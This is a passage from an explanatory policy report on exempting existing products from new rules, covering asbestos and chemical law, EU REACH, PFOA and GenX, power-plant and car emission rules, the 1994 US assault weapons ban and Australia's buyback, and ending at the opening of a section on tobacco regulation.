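By 2024 there was little ongoing use left to ban. Using a 3% discount rate, the EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at about $6,000 a year. Converting the plants would cost around $3 billion, but their owners would have converted most of them eventually, and the newer equipment uses less electricity. At the same discount rate, the agency estimated the rule's net effect on the industry at between a cost of $7 million a year and a saving of $1 million a year. Asbestos replacement brakes, which had caused so much trouble in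 1991, now made up only 0.002% of the market, and the alternatives cost about $5 more each. Most cars designed for asbestos brakes had presumably been scrapped.

The rule was still in force in early December 2026. The EPA considered rewriting it in 2025 but dropped the idea. Chemical companies challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. Judge Kurt Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) does not address whether the ban is lawful.

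Two months earlier the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). So it remains doubtful how many other existing chemicals the agency can ban under the amended act. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), one of the challengers, a government lawyer told the judges in the asbestos case that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical".

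### Europe's deadlines for old chemicals

The European Union at first separated old and new chemicals more sharply. About 100,000 substances were on its market when its rules for new chemicals took effect in 1981, and these were exempt from the testing the rules required. A company selling as little as 10 kilograms a year of a new chemical had to notify the authorities and submit test results.

The REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) replaced this system in June 2007 and largely abolished the distinction. A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties. It may not sell the substance without registering it. At 10 tons or more, the company must also assess the substance's safety. Companies making the same chemical share their data, partly to avoid repeating animal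 tests.

Existing chemicals got extra time if companies signed them up by December 2008:

| Deadline | Existing substances due for registration |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2010 | 1,000 tons or more a year, and some especially hazardous ones at lower volumes |
| May 31, 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tons a year |
| May 31, 2018 | 1 to 100 tons a year |

This treats grandfathering as a delay instead of a permanent exemption, as Varadarajan's billboard compromise does. High-volume chemicals came first because they were likely to expose the most people.

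Companies signed up about 143,000 substances in 2008, many of them just in case. By the last deadline they had registered about 21,500. Many of the rest had never reached one ton a year, so not all of them were products driven off the market. The EU now had a safety file on 21,500 substances, whereas the EPA had used its power to order tests on 185 in its first 26 years.

When the European Chemicals Agency checked a sample of the files, it found that many lacked required data, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share that the agency must check from 5% to 20%. Restrictions also came slowly, and by 2022 only 59 entries were on the list of substances that companies may not use without special authorization. EU officials had told GAO in 2005 that REACH would reverse the burden of proof. Companies did have to supply the data, but European authorities still had to make the case for most restrictions.

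The EU could be lenient towards old equipment as well. It banned chrysotile asbestos in almost everything from 2005, but let member states exempt the diaphragms in existing chlorine plants until July 2025.

### From PFOA to GenX

*Regrettable substitution* is the replacement of a harmful chemical with one that turns out to be similarly harmful or worse. It is most likely when the two chemicals are closely related, because a molecule that serves the same industrial purpose may also have the same effects in the body.

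DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon. PFOA belongs to the PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds that barely break down in nature. Because PFOA was an existing chemical, DuPont had not been required to submit it for review. By the early 2000s, scientists had found it in the blood of nearly all Americans, and studies had linked it to several diseases. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight companies to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals by 95% by 2010 and work towards eliminating them by 2015, but it did not attempt a ban.

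DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX. PFOA is a chain of eight carbon atoms, while the main GenX chemical has six carbons and an oxygen atom in the chain. This made it a new chemical, and DuPont sent the EPA a notice in 2008. The agency's reviewers worried that GenX, which resembled PFOA, would persist in the environment and might be toxic. In January 2009 they allowed production on condition that DuPont capture or destroy 99% of its emissions and do further tests.

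In 2013 researchers from the EPA and North Carolina universities sampled the Cape Fear River downstream of the DuPont plant near Fayetteville. The water entering a treatment plant that supplied Wilmington contained an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX, and ordinary treatment removed almost none of it. Most residents found out from a newspaper in 2017. North Carolina then set a health goal of 140 parts per trillion.

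At least some of the pollution came from an old process that nobody had reviewed, so this was not simply a failure of the new-chemical review. Chemours, which had taken over the plant from DuPont, said that GenX had been escaping as a by-product of that process since about 1980, long before it was used as a replacement. The 2009 order covered GenX that the company made on purpose, but not by-products.

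The substitution was also less clearly regrettable than it first appears. The EPA estimates a *reference dose* for such chemicals, the amount a person could probably swallow every day for life without harm. It set this at 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for PFOA in 2016 and 3 nanograms for GenX in 2021, which made the replacement look almost seven times as toxic as the original. In 2024 the agency re-examined PFOA and lowered its reference dose to 0.03 nanograms. By that figure, PFOA is about a hundred times as toxic per dose as GenX, partly because it stays in the body for years while GenX leaves within days.

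If everyone switched and the same amount reached people, *e* was almost 7 on the 2021 figures, which would mean that the switch greatly increased the harm. On the 2024 figures it was about 0.01, which would mean that the switch prevented 99% of the harm. These are crude estimates, because a reference dose includes safety factors and the amount reaching people was not really the same. The verdict on GenX changed between 2021 and 2024 because scientists had learned more about the chemical it replaced.

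The case of bisphenol A looks worse. After regulators acted against it, makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, which the EU listed in 2023 as a hormone disruptor that harms reproduction. Some regulators now prefer to restrict whole families of chemicals, as drug laws sometimes do.

### Whether strict rules kept out safer replacements

Huber's theory predicts that the stricter track for new chemicals did harm by keeping out products that were safer than the ones in use. The best American evidence for this is the 1,600 withdrawn notices. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up when the agency asked for tests on a chemical with an uncertain market, because they doubted they would earn back the cost. This is the same calculation as in Huber's pesticide example, and the agency made no such request for competing chemicals already in use.

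Some of those chemicals may have been safer than what they would have replaced. Others were probably dangerous, since companies sometimes withdrew a notice after hearing that the EPA planned to restrict the chemical. Nobody knows how many were in each group, because the chemicals were never tested.

The evidence from Europe before REACH is stronger. In the first two decades of the old rules, which required tests, companies there introduced only about 3,000 new substances. About 20,000 entered the US inventory between 1979 and 2005 without required tests. Part of the gap exists because the US total includes many polymers, which the EU mostly left out. Even so, compulsory testing from 10 kilograms probably discouraged some small-scale inventions. REACH raised the threshold for new substances to one ton, which suggests that European lawmakers thought so too.

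Most of the evidence suggests that screening of new chemicals in the United States before 2016 was too light to explain why so many old ones survived. A company could usually get a new chemical through on a notice with no health data and no fee for testing, and only about 5% of notices were withdrawn. GenX, a replacement that the reviewers had doubts about, reached the market with conditions attached. Asbestos-free brakes were already standard on most new cars when the court struck down the asbestos ban.

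The lack of data on old chemicals was probably a bigger obstacle to safer replacements than the stricter review of new ones. If nobody had tested an established solvent, a manufacturer could not tell whether a new one was safer and had little reason to pay more for it. Looser review of new chemicals would not have solved this problem, because it would not have produced data on the old ones.

The argument has become more persuasive since 2016. New chemicals now need a decision from an agency that regularly misses its deadlines, and while they wait, the chemicals they might replace stay on sale. The harm to health depends on how many of the waiting chemicals are safer, which is hard to know before the reviews are finished.

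## Old power plants and used cars under rules written for new ones

Boilers and cars wear out, unlike chemical formulas, so when Congress wrote clean-air rules for new power plants and new cars, it could hope that the dirtier old ones would not last long.

### The exemption for old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA power to set emission limits for new industrial plants and left existing ones mostly to the states. For coal-fired power plants, the most important limit was on sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. A large boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulfur coal.

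In 1977 Congress required new boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released, so burning low-sulfur coal was no longer enough to comply. In practice, new boilers needed a *scrubber*, which strips the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

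The 1977 law also created *New Source Review*, a permit process that an owner must complete before building a major source of pollution. The process took an average of 496 days for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014. An existing plant stayed exempt unless its owner made a "major modification" that increased emissions. Without that condition, an owner could have rebuilt an old plant piece by piece and kept the exemption forever. Routine maintenance did not count as a modification, but the boundary between the two was unclear.

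Congress expected the exempt plants to close over time because people then thought a power plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants already over twenty years old would close within "5 to 20 years". Yet Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

### The Gruenspecht effect

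In the early 1980s the economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out how a strict rule for new cars could make the air dirtier for a while. The rule makes new cars more expensive, so some buyers look for a used car instead, and used cars become more valuable. That changes what happens when an old car breaks down. Its owner will scrap it if

repair cost > value in working order − scrap value

In an invented example, a repair costs $1,500, and the car would be worth $1,600 afterwards or $300 as scrap. The repair adds only $1,300 to the car's value, so the owner scraps it. If the new rule raises the repaired car's value to $1,900, the repair adds $1,600 and the owner fixes the car. When many owners make this choice, the average car gets older, and older cars usually pollute more.

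The effect on total pollution depends on how many replacements the rule prevents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a town has 1,000 old cars that each emit 10 units of pollution a year. New cars emit 4 units, and drivers replace 100 old cars a year. A stricter standard cuts a new car's emissions to 3 units but raises its price, so drivers replace only 80 old cars a year.

| Year | Total emissions without the stricter standard | Total emissions with it |
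|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,400 | 9,440 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| 11 | 4,000 | 3,840 |
| 13 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The town has dirtier air for ten years and cleaner air after that. The later gains do not outweigh the earlier losses until the fourteenth year.

Replacing an old car cuts emissions by 6 units without the stricter standard and by 7 with it, so the standard raises emissions at first only if replacements fall by more than a seventh. If the standard had cut a new car's emissions from 4 units to only 3.9, a drop in replacements of less than 2% would have been enough to raise emissions. The risk is therefore greatest when new products are already much cleaner than old ones and the rule requires a small, expensive improvement.

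### What happened to cars

In his 1982 paper *Differentiated Regulation*, Gruenspecht applied this reasoning to the 1981 US standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He combined his estimates of how sales and scrapping respond to prices with the cost of meeting the standards. Stavins reports that new car sales fell by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. After six years, all three were lower than they would have been under the old standards. Given the paper's date, these figures must be mostly projections.

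Gruenspecht also considered a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars, which gave cleaner air than the new standards alone or no new standards. In 2001 he found a worse case in California, which had required manufacturers to include zero-emission cars among those they sold there in 1998. Manufacturers would have spread the cost over their other models, cutting new car sales by 2% to 3%. The extra pollution from older cars would have outweighed the benefit of the electric ones.

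Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) later used much better data on scrapping in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, combining US vehicle registrations with used-car prices, mainly from 1999 to 2009. They used gasoline prices to identify changes in used-car prices that were unrelated to repair costs. When gasoline becomes more expensive, a fuel-efficient used car gains value compared with one that uses more fuel. They found that a 10% rise in used cars' value reduces the rate at which owners scrap them by about 7%.

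They then put this figure into a model of the US car market to study fuel-economy standards, which also apply only to new cars. They estimated that 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings from the tighter standards set in 2012 would be lost because people would keep used cars longer. The loss rose to 21% when they assumed gasoline cost $3 a gallon instead of $1.83. Large used vehicles with poor fuel economy gained the most value, because the standards encouraged manufacturers to sell fewer new ones.

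This is the effect Gruenspecht projected, but much weaker. In his projection, longer use of old cars cancelled the whole carbon monoxide benefit for about four years. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's model, it cancels roughly a seventh of the fuel savings. The studies cover different rules and decades, and neither supports the claim that regulating only new cars is useless in the long run.

### What happened to power plants

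The evidence that the exemption kept old power plants open is fairly strong. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 privately owned utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that regulation raised the average age of their equipment by 3.29 years, or about 25%.

The newest estimate, from the published version of the boiler study, is larger. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) compare exempt boilers with regulated ones, using new data on each state's own sulfur rules. They find that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held for twenty years, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption.

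Owners also ran the exempt boilers for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. Scrubbers are expensive to run, so when demand was low a utility could save money by turning down its new, clean plant and keeping the old one at full power. The study estimates that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

Researchers disagree more about whether the longer lives increased pollution. Maloney and Brady (1988) concluded that delayed retirements harmed the environment. Nelson and colleagues later found that the age of a utility's equipment had no statistically significant effect on its emissions, and that emissions would have been about 35% higher without regulation. Stavins suggests that age may not have had a significant effect because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a new plant may not have been much cleaner than the one it would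 have replaced.

*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) offers another explanation. The paper uses records of about 1,800 boilers a year, 87% of them exempt in 1985, to model when owners scrap a boiler and what they build next. In this model, making the standard for new boilers 10% stricter led owners to scrap fewer old ones, as Gruenspecht's theory predicts. But emissions were 10% lower after ten years, because the new boilers that owners decided not to build were coal boilers. Car buyers in Gruenspecht's model could not choose between fuels.

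In Heutel's model, ending the exemption altogether in 1985 had a much larger effect, cutting emissions by 60% by 1995. Owners replaced many coal boilers with oil or gas ones. When Heutel ruled out changing fuels, owners installed scrubbers instead, and emissions still fell by 55%.

However, the reduction shrank to about 5% when Heutel modeled the rule as a charge on total emissions instead of on emissions per unit of fuel. Owners could then comply by running old boilers less, and had little reason to replace them. The per-unit version is closer to the actual law, which limits emissions per unit of heat, but the 60% figure depends a good deal on that assumption.

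Defenders and critics of the Clean Air Act disagree partly because they compare its strict rules for new plants with different alternatives. Defenders can point out that these rules probably reduced sulfur pollution more than weaker rules for new plants would have, even though the strict rules kept old plants open. Critics can point out that the Act left in place a lot of pollution that a rule covering every plant would have prevented.

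### Lawsuits over maintenance

As the plants aged, their owners had to keep repairing them, and a lot of money came to depend on the vague distinction between maintenance and modification. In November 1999 the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits against electric utilities, and the EPA issued an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (Congressional Research Service, *Air Quality and Electricity*). The government alleged that the utilities had been rebuilding old plants for years without permits. The companies said they had only replaced worn parts and that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the rules.

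The industry also argued that the rule discouraged useful repairs. Bushnell and Wolfram's *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006) describes Detroit Edison's plan to replace failing turbine blades with more efficient ones. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification. The company agreed not to run the plant harder than before to avoid having to install new pollution controls.

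Such cases seem to have changed investment more than anything else. In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them and so faced little risk from the lawsuits. They found that tougher enforcement reduced investment at the plants without scrubbers but had no discernible effect on their emissions. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2007), however, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov found that emissions fell at plants the government was more likely to sue. Enforcement may therefore have reduced emissions at some old plants, but it was a slow and uncertain way to do it.

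### A common limit on sulfur dioxide

In 1990 Congress instead capped power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year from 2000, compared with around 16 million tons from coal-fired generation in 1990. It divided the total into *allowances*, each permitting one ton, which companies could buy and sell. The program began with the largest coal plants in 1995 and covered nearly all coal plants from 2000, whatever their age.

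Owners of existing plants received most of their allowances free, based largely on how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. Pollution now cost them money anyway, because they could sell any allowances they didn't use. If an allowance sold for $150, an old plant emitting 20,000 tons a year used up $3 million worth. The owner could buy cleaner coal, install a scrubber or close the plant, and would keep the money saved.

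The free allowances Congress gave out also favored existing firms, but as Bialek and colleagues explain, an owner kept receiving them even after retiring the plant. Under New Source Review, an owner who scrapped an old boiler lost the boiler's exemption. Both laws compensated people who had invested under the old rules, but only New Source Review rewarded them for keeping the old equipment running.

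A cap also prevents the Gruenspecht effect from raising total emissions, since the limit applies regardless of the plants' ages. But it does not ensure that any particular plant becomes clean. In 2004, 45% of the capacity of large US coal boilers had no controls for either sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). People living near such a plant could gain little from reductions made elsewhere. The cap also left New Source Review in place, so a new coal plant still needed both a scrubber and allowances, which helps explain why the old exemption continued to influence retirements.

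Cars are harder to cover this way, because regulators would have to measure the exhaust of millions of them rather than a few thousand smokestacks. A gasoline tax does cover every car, though only its fuel use. Stavins cites estimates that saving a gallon cost society 41 to 63 cents through fuel-economy standards, compared with 8 cents through a small tax. He warns that this comparison overstates the tax's advantage, because the standards saved more fuel and each further gallon is more expensive to save.

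### Ending the exemption at once or in stages

Nash and Revesz's 2007 article found no fairness argument for exemptions without significant limits, and theirs is the stronger position in the dispute over old power plants. By 2000, a plant built in 1960 had been running for forty years, long enough for its owner to have recovered the investment. The rules also made competing new plants more expensive, so the exempt old plant was worth more than it would have been if Congress had passed no law.

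Revesz and Jack Lienke made the case more bluntly in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), which blames the exemption for "grave and lasting consequences for public health". In the debate published as *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), they also argue that the exemption discouraged utilities from both updating old plants and building new ones. In their view, later rules for coal plants, including the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, were attempts to deal with a problem that Congress had created in 1970.

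The main reason to phase out an exemption gradually is the cost of retrofitting. If a plant has five years left, its owner has only five years to recover the cost of a scrubber, and a small plant spreads that cost over less electricity. A deadline announced well in advance lets the owner run such a plant until it closes and spend the money on its replacement. Stavins favors phasing out exemptions selectively, starting where they do the most damage. They probably do the most damage in industries where equipment lasts a long time and newer equipment is much cleaner.

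By that standard, power plants needed an early deadline and cars could have a later one, although cars had also begun to last much longer by the time Stavins wrote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that legislators would keep to a fixed end date, because firms would offer political support in return for an extension. It prefers applying the same standards or taxes to every source from the start. The sulfur program came close to that, and its free allowances probably made the program easier for the owners of old plants to accept.

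## The 1994 US ban on new assault weapons and large magazines

When Congress banned certain new guns and magazines in 1994, it left millions of older ones in private hands. Unlike old boilers and cars, which owners eventually scrap, a well-kept gun can last for decades, and its owner can usually sell it. The ban therefore became a test of what stopping new sales can achieve when people can still buy the old product second-hand.

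### What the law banned and what it exempted

The ban took effect on September 13, 1994. It covered some *semiautomatic* guns, which the law called assault weapons. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and loads the next automatically. The law named 18 models and variations, including the Colt AR-15 rifle and the TEC-9 pistol, and generally covered any other semiautomatic with at least two features from a list. For rifles, the list included a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Most semiautomatic guns stayed legal.

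Congress also banned *large-capacity magazines*, detachable ammunition containers that hold more than ten rounds. This part of the law affected many more guns than the ban on assault weapons, because many legal guns could use such magazines.

Assault weapons and large magazines made before the ban were exempt, and owners could keep or sell them. Legislators had considered requiring registration of later sales of the exempt guns but dropped the idea while drafting the bill. Companies could also keep importing foreign magazines if they certified that these were made before the ban, a claim American officials could hardly check. The ban would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

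### The size of the stock

The main evaluation of the ban, funded by the Justice Department, is *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004). It estimates that the ban exempted more than 1.5 million assault weapons and, based on gun industry figures, at least 25 million large magazines.

The debate in Congress had already enlarged the stock of assault weapons. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become valuable, advertised prices rose, sometimes by 50% or more, and manufacturers made more than twice as many in 1994 as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the research organization RAND, found limited evidence of a similar rush before such bans in general.

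Importers brought in another 4.8 million magazines from 1994 through 2000, 3.7 million of them in 1999. They had permission to import 47.2 million, although some may have asked for more than they could find.

A simple formula shows what this does to a ban on new production:

stock next year = stock this year × (1 − share lost or broken) + new arrivals

Suppose that 1% of magazines break or disappear each year, which is an invented figure. With no imports, 25 million magazines would shrink to 22.6 million over the ban's ten years. But imports averaged about 690,000 a year, or 2.7% of the original stock, so the total would have grown unless owners were losing magazines faster than that. (For downloaded model weights, the share lost to wear is zero.)

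The total stock of guns is a poor guide to what criminals can get. In 17 cities, guns less than three years old made up 22% to 54% of the guns police seized, depending on the age of the person who had them. Criminals seem to rely heavily on recent sales, so a ban on new guns could affect them long before the national stock shrinks much. A ban on new magazines would have less of this early effect, because criminals can use old magazines in new guns.

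### What happened to criminal use

Koper and colleagues mainly used police records of recovered guns. Gun crime was falling anyway, so they compared the banned guns' share of all crime guns before and after 1994, rather than their number. The share fell in all six places they studied, by 17% to 72%, and by about a third in most.

The fall was steeper in national records of guns that police asked the federal firearms bureau to trace, where assault weapons' share dropped from 5.4% in 1992–93 to 1.6% in 2001–02. These figures overstate the decline because police were once especially likely to request traces of assault weapons and later began tracing many more ordinary guns.

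Few police departments record magazine size. In three places, the researchers could compare both parts of the ban:

| Guns counted | Banned assault weapons, before and after | Guns with large magazines, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, violent crimes | 2.1% → 1.2% | 14.0% → 14.4% |
| Milwaukee County, murder investigations | 5.9% → 4.9% | 20.9% → 32.4% |
| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska, serious crimes | 3.6% → 2.1% | 26.2% → 22.4% (handguns only) |

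The Milwaukee and Alaska figures for assault weapons are each based on fewer than 30 of these guns, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But the pattern for magazines is fairly clear. Nearly a decade after the ban, there was no convincing evidence that criminals used large magazines less than before. In Baltimore, the share of all recovered guns that had large magazines was 24% lower in 2002–03 than in 1993, but the share among guns linked to violent crimes had barely changed.

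### Why the guns declined and the magazines did not

Most of the decline in assault weapons came from pistols such as the TEC-9. Prices for these pistols held steady through the 1990s while prices for other handguns common in crime fell, so these pistols became relatively expensive. Koper and colleagues suspected that collectors and speculators were holding many of the exempt pistols. If so, the stock remained large, but much of it was out of criminals' reach.

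Handgun magazines rose far more in price, and in 1998 they still cost nearly 80% more than in 1993. But before the ban, a large magazine for a TEC-9 cost about $16.50 from a distributor, while the pistol cost about $260 in a shop. Doubling the magazine's price would add only about 6% to the combined cost, which is unlikely to deter someone who can afford the gun.

The evaluation attributes the continued use of large magazines mainly to the "immense stock" of exempt ones and to later imports. This is plausible, but the researchers could not tell whether criminals had acquired their magazines before or after the ban. They also found no rise in criminal use after imports surged in 1999, although a rise might be expected if supply were the main constraint. Guns with large magazines were also becoming popular just before the ban, which may be part of the explanation. Of the handguns acquired in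 1993 and 1994, 38% had magazines of ten or more rounds, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier.

It is also unclear how much difference a ban on resale would have made. Maryland prohibited further transfers of exempt assault pistols, yet the banned guns' share fell by 34% in Baltimore, about the same as in Miami and St. Louis. The share fell most in Boston, by 72%, and Massachusetts had added its own restrictions in 1998. But Boston's figures from after the ban took effect cover only 2000 to 2002, so the larger fall may just reflect the extra time that had passed.

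### How much harm the ban could prevent

Koper and colleagues tentatively estimated that the ban prevented almost 2,900 crimes with assault weapons in 2002. They assumed that the offenders committed the same crimes with other guns. That makes *q* equal to 1 in the formula 1 − *qe*, so the ban reduced harm only if the other guns were less effective. Many of those guns could use the same large magazines, which probably kept *e* close to 1.

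The ban on large magazines had more potential to reduce harm. In a study of handgun attacks in one city, about 3% of shootings involved more than ten shots, and these accounted for nearly 5% of the people hit. According to the evaluation, 5% is a reasonable upper limit on how far the ban could reduce the number of people shot, and the real effect would probably be smaller. Even a 1% reduction would have meant 588 fewer people shot in 2000.

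The researchers found no sign that gun attacks had become less deadly, and they did not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. They also thought it was too early for a final verdict, because the ban exempted existing weapons and magazines, so any effect would be gradual. That is a fair point, but defenders of any disappointing ban could make the same argument for more time. It would help to predict in advance how fast the exempted stock should shrink. Congress gave this ban ten years without such a prediction and let it expire on September 13, 2004.

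### Copies that met the letter of the law

Manufacturers could legally sell new versions of the banned guns after removing a few features. The law banned "copies or duplicates" of the named models, but officials concentrated on exact copies. The maker of the TEC-9 replaced it with the AB-10, short for "after ban". It lacked a threaded barrel and a barrel shroud but was otherwise identical, and it accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines.

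Legislators had removed a ban on "substantial substitutes" from the bill, a phrase that might have covered such guns. (Drug laws have tried similarity tests of this kind.)

Pistol buyers showed little interest in legal copies of the banned guns. Production of assault pistols and their legal versions fell by 80% between 1993–94 and 1996–97, and it kept falling. Rifle buyers were more willing to buy the legal versions. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51% over the same period, then rose by 156% by 1999–2000. In 1999, companies made more of these rifles, now in legal form, than in 1994.

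The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimated that gun makers had produced more than a million "post-ban" assault weapons with only cosmetic changes. If that is right, the total stock of banned guns and near-copies grew by roughly two-thirds while the ban was in force.

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records that opponents of the ban also called the listed features largely cosmetic. But they concluded that the law had singled out guns no different from other semiautomatics. Both sides agreed about what manufacturers had done, but not about whether Congress should have banned more guns or fewer.

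Copies of the banned guns weakened the ban's effect on crime but did not cancel it. When Koper and colleagues counted the copies as assault weapons, assault weapons' share of crime guns still fell by 29% in Baltimore and 24% in St. Louis, though not in Milwaukee. A 1998 order banned imports of 58 more foreign rifles because they could take large military magazines, whatever other features they had. By 2002, police requests to trace these rifles had fallen by 30%. This is tentative evidence that a test based on what a gun can do is harder to design around than one based on its other features.

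### The dispute over mass shootings

Public mass shootings account for less than 1% of American gun homicides, so a ban could affect them without visibly changing the total. But they are so rare that estimates of that effect depend heavily on how researchers count the shootings.

Lundberg, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Public Mass Shootings*, counted 184 shootings in public places from 1966 to 2022 in which at least four people died, excluding the attacker. They fitted separate trends to a five-year moving average, which rose by 0.10 shootings a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 a year during it, and rose by 0.20 a year afterwards. From these trends they estimated that the ban prevented five shootings and that keeping it would have prevented up to 38 more by 2022.

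The raw counts look less favorable to the ban. There were 55 mass shootings in the 29 years before it (about 1.9 a year), 34 in the ten years the study treats as the ban period (3.4 a year), and 95 in the next 18 years (about 5.3 a year). Mass shootings were therefore more common during the ban than over the whole period before it. The estimate of five depends on assuming that the earlier rise would have continued without the ban. The figure of 38 depends on extending the ban-era trend for another 18 years, and the study acknowledges that its uncertainty grows with time.

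The moving average also makes it harder to tell when changes happened, since the value for 1995 mostly reflects 1991 to 1994. The study's best evidence is that shootings involving assault weapons or large magazines declined during the ban and rose afterwards, while the trend in other mass shootings was fairly flat.

An earlier paper, *Changes in US mass shooting deaths* (DiMaggio and colleagues, 2019), met similar objections. Reason's *Joe Biden Concedes the 'Assault Weapon' Ban He Wants To Revive* points out that the paper's data show only 15 fewer deaths during the ban than before it, and that the pre-ban period was two years longer. DiMaggio and colleagues had conceded that an observational study could not determine whether the ban caused the decline.

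Louis Klarevas, an academic expert on mass shootings, also objected that they had misclassified many of the guns. They replied that they had not tried to determine which guns the 1994 law would have covered, as The Federalist (2023), a conservative outlet, reported. This seriously weakens the evidence about that law, though it does not undermine the count of deaths.

The definition of a mass shooting is disputed. Stanford Law School's *The Assault Weapon Ban Saved Lives* (2019) defends an analysis of shootings with at least six deaths against the criticism that the threshold should have been four.

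It is also hard to explain why mass shooters would respond to a ban that left so many weapons in circulation. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that some attackers want military-looking weapons to play a role, and may not accept a substitute. But a 2025 study of school shootings, *The only friend I had was my gun*, found that access shifted to private homes, with attackers commonly using guns already there. Only two of 24 school shooters between 1993 and 2005 had obtained their guns legally. The shift began before the ban, and the study did not find that school shootings declined while the ban was in force.

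Reviews of the research are cautious and tend to favor the magazine limit over the assault weapon ban. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports limited evidence that magazine bans may reduce mass shootings and deaths in them. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) found magazine bans promising for reducing the number of victims, but found no apparent causal link between assault weapon bans and the rate of mass public shootings. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes RAND's finding that the evidence on total homicides is inconclusive for both kinds of ban. These findings are compatible because mass shootings account for a small share of all homicides.

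### Australia's buyback

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most civilian ownership of semiautomatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. Owners had to hand in the banned guns they already owned and received compensation. The government collected about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the country's total.

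Researchers disagree about the reforms' effect. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) compared states that handed in more guns with states that handed in fewer, and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with a similar but much less certain effect on gun homicides. *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (Baker and McPhedran, 2007) projected earlier trends forward and found that gun suicide was the only kind of death the reforms might have influenced.

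Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) counted 13 mass shootings with at least five deaths in Australia in the 18 years through the Port Arthur massacre, and none from then until May 2016. Gun deaths also fell faster after the reforms than before. But suicides and homicides without guns fell too, so Chapman, Alpers and Jones could not say how much of the decline the reforms had caused. Australia had also tightened its rules on licensing, registration and storage, which makes the effect of the buyback hard to isolate.

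The buyback reduced the stock of guns only once, and Australians kept buying the types that remained legal. By 2025 they owned more guns in total than before the buyback. After gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach that December, the federal government announced another buyback.

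## Cigarettes and the stricter rules for newer nicotine products

Cigarettes are far more dangerous than the newer nicotine products, whereas the guns exempted in 1994 were about as deadly as the ones Congress banned. Cigarettes burn tobacco, and the smoke causes most of the harm. E-cigarettes heat a liquid into an aerosol that users inhale, and nicotine pouches sit under the lip, so neither burns anything. American law nevertheless allows cigarettes to be sold but requires manufacturers to get permission before selling most of the products that might replace them.

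### The cut-off date of February 15, 2007

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco products and divided them by date. A product that was on the US market on February 15, 2007, may stay there without review. House members introduced an earlier version of the bill, the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2007), on that day, which has no medical significance. One advantage of choosing a past date was that manufacturers could not rush out products to beat it, as gun makers did in 1994.

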